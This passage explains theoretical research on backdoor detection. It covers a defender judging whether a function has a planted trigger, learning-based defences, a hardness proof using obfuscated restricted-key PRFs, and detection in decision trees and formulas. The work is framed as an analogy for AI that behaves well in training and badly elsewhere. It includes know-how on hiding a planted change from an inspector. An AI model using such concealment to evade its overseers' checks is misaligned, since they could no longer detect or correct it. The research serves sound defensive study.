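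The defender sees the function's full description, which for a network would include its weights, and a specific input to judge. Christiano and colleagues include this input because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown that without one, even a defender who reads the weights may be unable to tell a changed model from a clean one. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of f and f*. Christiano and colleagues study this problem as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, though such a system would not choose at random when to behave badly.

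A defender with unlimited computing time almost always wins if ε is small enough. It draws random examples from the function it received, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. A small sample is unlikely to contain any of the rare inputs where f and f* differ, so the new function resembles the original f. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes errors rare. The same defence works in polynomial time for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. Classes that contain PRFs cannot be learned efficiently, so this defence does not run in polynomial time for them, although some other defence might.

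Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits of unrestricted depth, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and they are enough to build PRFs. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size the obfuscator started from. Jain, Lin and Sahai have constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

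In the proof, f is an obfuscated PRF, and f* matches it everywhere except at the trigger. The PRF is a special type with restricted keys, each of which computes the function at every input but one and reveals nothing useful about the value at that input. The obfuscation hides that f* contains a restricted key, and the restricted key hides whether the output at the trigger is correct. An efficient defender therefore has only a negligible advantage over guessing, even though it can read the whole circuit.

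The theorem does not cover TC0, because both f and f* must belong to the class and the proof does not bound the depth of the obfuscated circuits by a constant. Christiano and colleagues leave the question open even for circuits of logarithmic depth, which can compute everything that TC0 circuits can. An efficient defence for log-depth circuits would also work for TC0, and hence for single forward passes at log precision, because a defender could first translate the network into a log-depth circuit. A proof that no such defence exists for log-depth circuits would not rule one out for TC0, because the attacker might need the extra depth.

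A defender can sometimes do much better by reading a function than by learning it, as decision trees show. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If f and f* are trees of polynomial size that differ on very few random inputs, the trigger must lead to an unusually deep leaf in at least one of them. The attacker chose f before the trigger was drawn, so a random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in f, and the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*. The defender can follow the suspicious input down the tree and check how deep it goes, which takes no longer than computing the answer. Formulas, which are equivalent to circuits of logarithmic depth, are harder to check this way. Christiano and colleagues give a formula with a planted change in which every gate receives only combinations of inputs that are common on random data, so looking for rare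 activity at individual gates would miss the change.
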